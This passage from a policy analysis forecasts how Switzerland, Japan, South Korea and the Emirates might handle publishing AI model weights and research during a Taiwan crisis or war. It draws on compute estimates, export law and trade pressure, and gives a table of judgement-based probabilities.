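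6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

That is about 30 percent of the central estimate for Mistral's Large 4. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole of Alps could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 60 days, enough to match Large 4, but other scientists in Switzerland would have to stop using the machine during that time. The United States could refuse to sell a replacement for Alps, but it could not easily take away the existing machine, which opened in 2024 and might serve until about 2030.

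As a neutral country, Switzerland can release a model to everyone or withhold it from everyone, but sharing it with only one side would be awkward. EPFL and ETH Zurich are federal institutions, so Beijing could treat anything they gave only to American agencies as help from the Swiss state.

Restricted release has the same problem. Suppose ETH Zurich let only vetted researchers use a model and approved 200 Americans and no Chinese. This would look biased even if the rules were neutral. Publishing openly spares Swiss officials from deciding who qualifies. They would probably withhold a model completely only if it endangered everyone, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

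The main doubt is whether Switzerland would stick to this, since it gave way to American pressure over trade in 1951. But Apertus has hundreds of contributors and an audience that expects new versions, so a long pause in publishing would be hard to explain.

### Japan's model programmes

Japan funds AI development through several programmes with different approaches to openness. GENIAC, which the economy ministry started in 2024, subsidises computing power for companies and gives them considerable freedom in how they license their models. With its support, the start-up Stockmark published a 100-billion-parameter model that anyone could use commercially, while Preferred Networks published one of the same size for non-commercial use only.

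The National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo is more consistently open. It leads LLM-jp, a group of academic and company researchers, which released a 172-billion-parameter model and its training data in December 2024. Another group trained a model on Fugaku, a supercomputer with processors designed by the Japanese company Fujitsu. Japan can therefore train language models without Nvidia, though the Fugaku model had only 13 billion parameters and used roughly 1/700 of the computation of Large 4.

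Japanese newspapers reported a much larger project in December 2025. The government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years to help a new company build a trillion-parameter model for Japanese industry. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were to be involved. If that model became the basis for factory robots and military systems, officials would have far more reason to control it than they have had to control LLM-jp.

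Japanese export law is more permissive about publication than EU law. It exempts both technology that is already public and the act of providing technology in order to make it public, such as sending a paper to a journal. A researcher in Tokyo therefore has a stronger defence than one in Paris against the argument that uploading the work needs a licence. But the exemption is in a ministerial ordinance, so the economy ministry could narrow it without a vote in parliament.

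### South Korea's competition

South Korea has made publication part of a national contest. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build foundation models from scratch, with government help paying for chips and data. By early January 2026 all five had posted models on Hugging Face. The largest, from SK Telecom, had 519 billion parameters.

The ministry then eliminated two teams. One was Naver, South Korea's biggest search company, which lost its place because it had used a component with weights from Qwen. The government wanted models that did not depend on foreign weights, and it used open release partly to let Korean companies build on the results. It could help those companies almost as well by giving each a private copy, so the programme could survive a wartime decision to stop publishing.

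A law on industrial secrets could make such a decision easier to enforce. It requires the owner of a "national core technology" developed with state money to get government approval before transferring it abroad. If ministers added large language models to the list, the law would most obviously apply to the teams in the competition, though a court might have to decide whether a public upload counted as a transfer.

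*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) classes South Korea with Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have enough technology and diplomatic room to deal with both Washington and Beijing. It lists delaying commitments while keeping access to both sides as one of their strategies. Longer staged releases would fit this strategy, since South Korea could tell Washington it was testing a model and tell Beijing it still intended to publish.

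### Why Taiwan matters more in Tokyo and Seoul

Japan's westernmost inhabited island, Yonaguni, is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan. More than 50,000 American troops are stationed in Japan and about 28,500 in South Korea, and China would have military reasons to strike the bases they use. No European capital would face a comparable risk in the first week of a war.

Japanese leaders have also said more about fighting. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for using force to defend an ally. China discouraged its citizens from visiting Japan and in January 2026 banned exports of dual-use items for Japanese military use. A Japanese lab that posted a strong model during a war would be giving it to China, which already restricts exports to Japan.

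North Korea might exploit a war over Taiwan, so South Korea would want to keep its forces at home and avoid provoking Beijing. Samsung and SK Hynix also make a large share of their memory chips in China, where the government could seize or close their factories. But those two companies produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's AI chips need. If Washington threatened to withhold finished chips from Korean labs, Seoul could threaten to withhold memory in return.

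A war would also damage the supply of chips. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced processors in Taiwan, and a blockade could stop most shipments. Washington would then have few new chips to offer. Labs might care more about their place in the queue, or they might decide that they would get no chips whatever they did and publish anyway. Japan and South Korea would be less likely to risk publishing, because they would need American weapons as well as chips.

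### The forecasts

The table shows the chance of publication within six months, as the table for France, Britain and Canada does. The last column assumes that Japan and South Korea are fighting and that the Emirates and Switzerland have stayed out. All the figures are judgements.

| Country and output | Crisis | Regional war | General war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, weights | Short delay (85%) | Long delay for the largest models (50%) | Mostly private (35%) |
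| Emirates, papers | Normal (95%) | Some methods held back (85%) | Review of sensitive methods (70%) |
| Switzerland, weights | Normal (95%) | Published after more testing (80%) | Published, under heavy pressure (65%) |
| Switzerland, papers | Normal (95%) | Normal (95%) | Mostly normal (85%) |
| Japan, weights | Delay of weeks (75%) | Depends on whether China attacks Japan (40%) | Private (5%) |
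| Japan, papers | Normal (95%) | Review of military subjects (75%) | Wide review (40%) |
| South Korea, weights | Short delay (80%) | Repeated delays (50%) | Private (10%) |
| South Korea, papers | Normal (95%) | Mostly normal (80%) | Wide review (45%) |

Japan's 40 percent for a regional war combines two very different outcomes. It assumes a 40 percent chance that China attacks Japan or Japan joins in, after which a lab would publish its best model only 10 percent of the time, and a 60 percent chance that Japan stays out, in which case the lab would publish 60 percent of the time:

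0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40

If South Korea has a 20 percent chance of being drawn into the war, the same calculation gives 50 percent. Saudi Arabia has no row because Humain has published too little to support an estimate. Saudi Arabia would probably behave like the Emirates, but it would have less to lose by keeping its models private.

The Emirati figures should rise if G42's approval becomes permanent with no condition on publishing, and fall if TII or MBZUAI has to apply to Washington for its next chips. The Swiss figures should fall if the universities start to rely on American money for the successor to Alps. For Japan, the release terms of the trillion-parameter model will be the best early sign.

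### Where others might publish

Researchers who could no longer publish at home might look to Switzerland first. It has strong universities, a large public supercomputer and a reputation for neutrality, which led the RISC-V foundation to move there. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, runs Zenodo, a free repository where anyone can share research files. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024, but it still publishes its results for everyone, including Russians.

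Zenodo normally limits an upload to 50 gigabytes, which is plenty for papers, code and small models but far too little for a trillion-parameter model like Large 4. A foreign host would also give a French lab limited protection, because EU export law would still apply to the lab. To escape French rules, the researchers would have to move to Switzerland and do the work there.

The Emirates could offer much more money and computing power. MBZUAI's institute already has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley, so it could recruit people whose employers had stopped publishing. But the Silicon Valley office also gives American officials direct power over the institute, because unpublished model weights on a server there are subject to American export rules. Two American companies, Amazon and Cerebras, also help host K2 Horizon. Researchers would also depend on a government that could end open publication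 almost immediately.

American pressure on the Emirates would probably start with chips. Officials could let G42's approval run out, stall an application from MBZUAI or hint that the country might lose the status it gained in July 2026. They would not need to mention publishing in writing for Sheikh Tahnoun to understand the request, and a lab under the state would probably find reasons to delay publication.

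Pressure on Switzerland would more likely come through trade. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest rates it imposed. By November the two governments had agreed to cut it to 15 percent, after Swiss companies promised to invest heavily in the United States. Switzerland is outside the EU, so it had no larger bloc to retaliate on its behalf. A threat to restore the tariff would hurt watchmakers and machine builders, who might then ask the government why a university model was worth losing export business over.

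Switzerland could still be a good place to publish papers, because a US tariff over ordinary academic publishing would look absurd even in wartime and would anger American scientists. A Swiss release of a model that rivalled the best Chinese ones would be a much bigger provocation. Apertus was far below that level in 2025, which is probably one reason nobody in Washington has objected to it.
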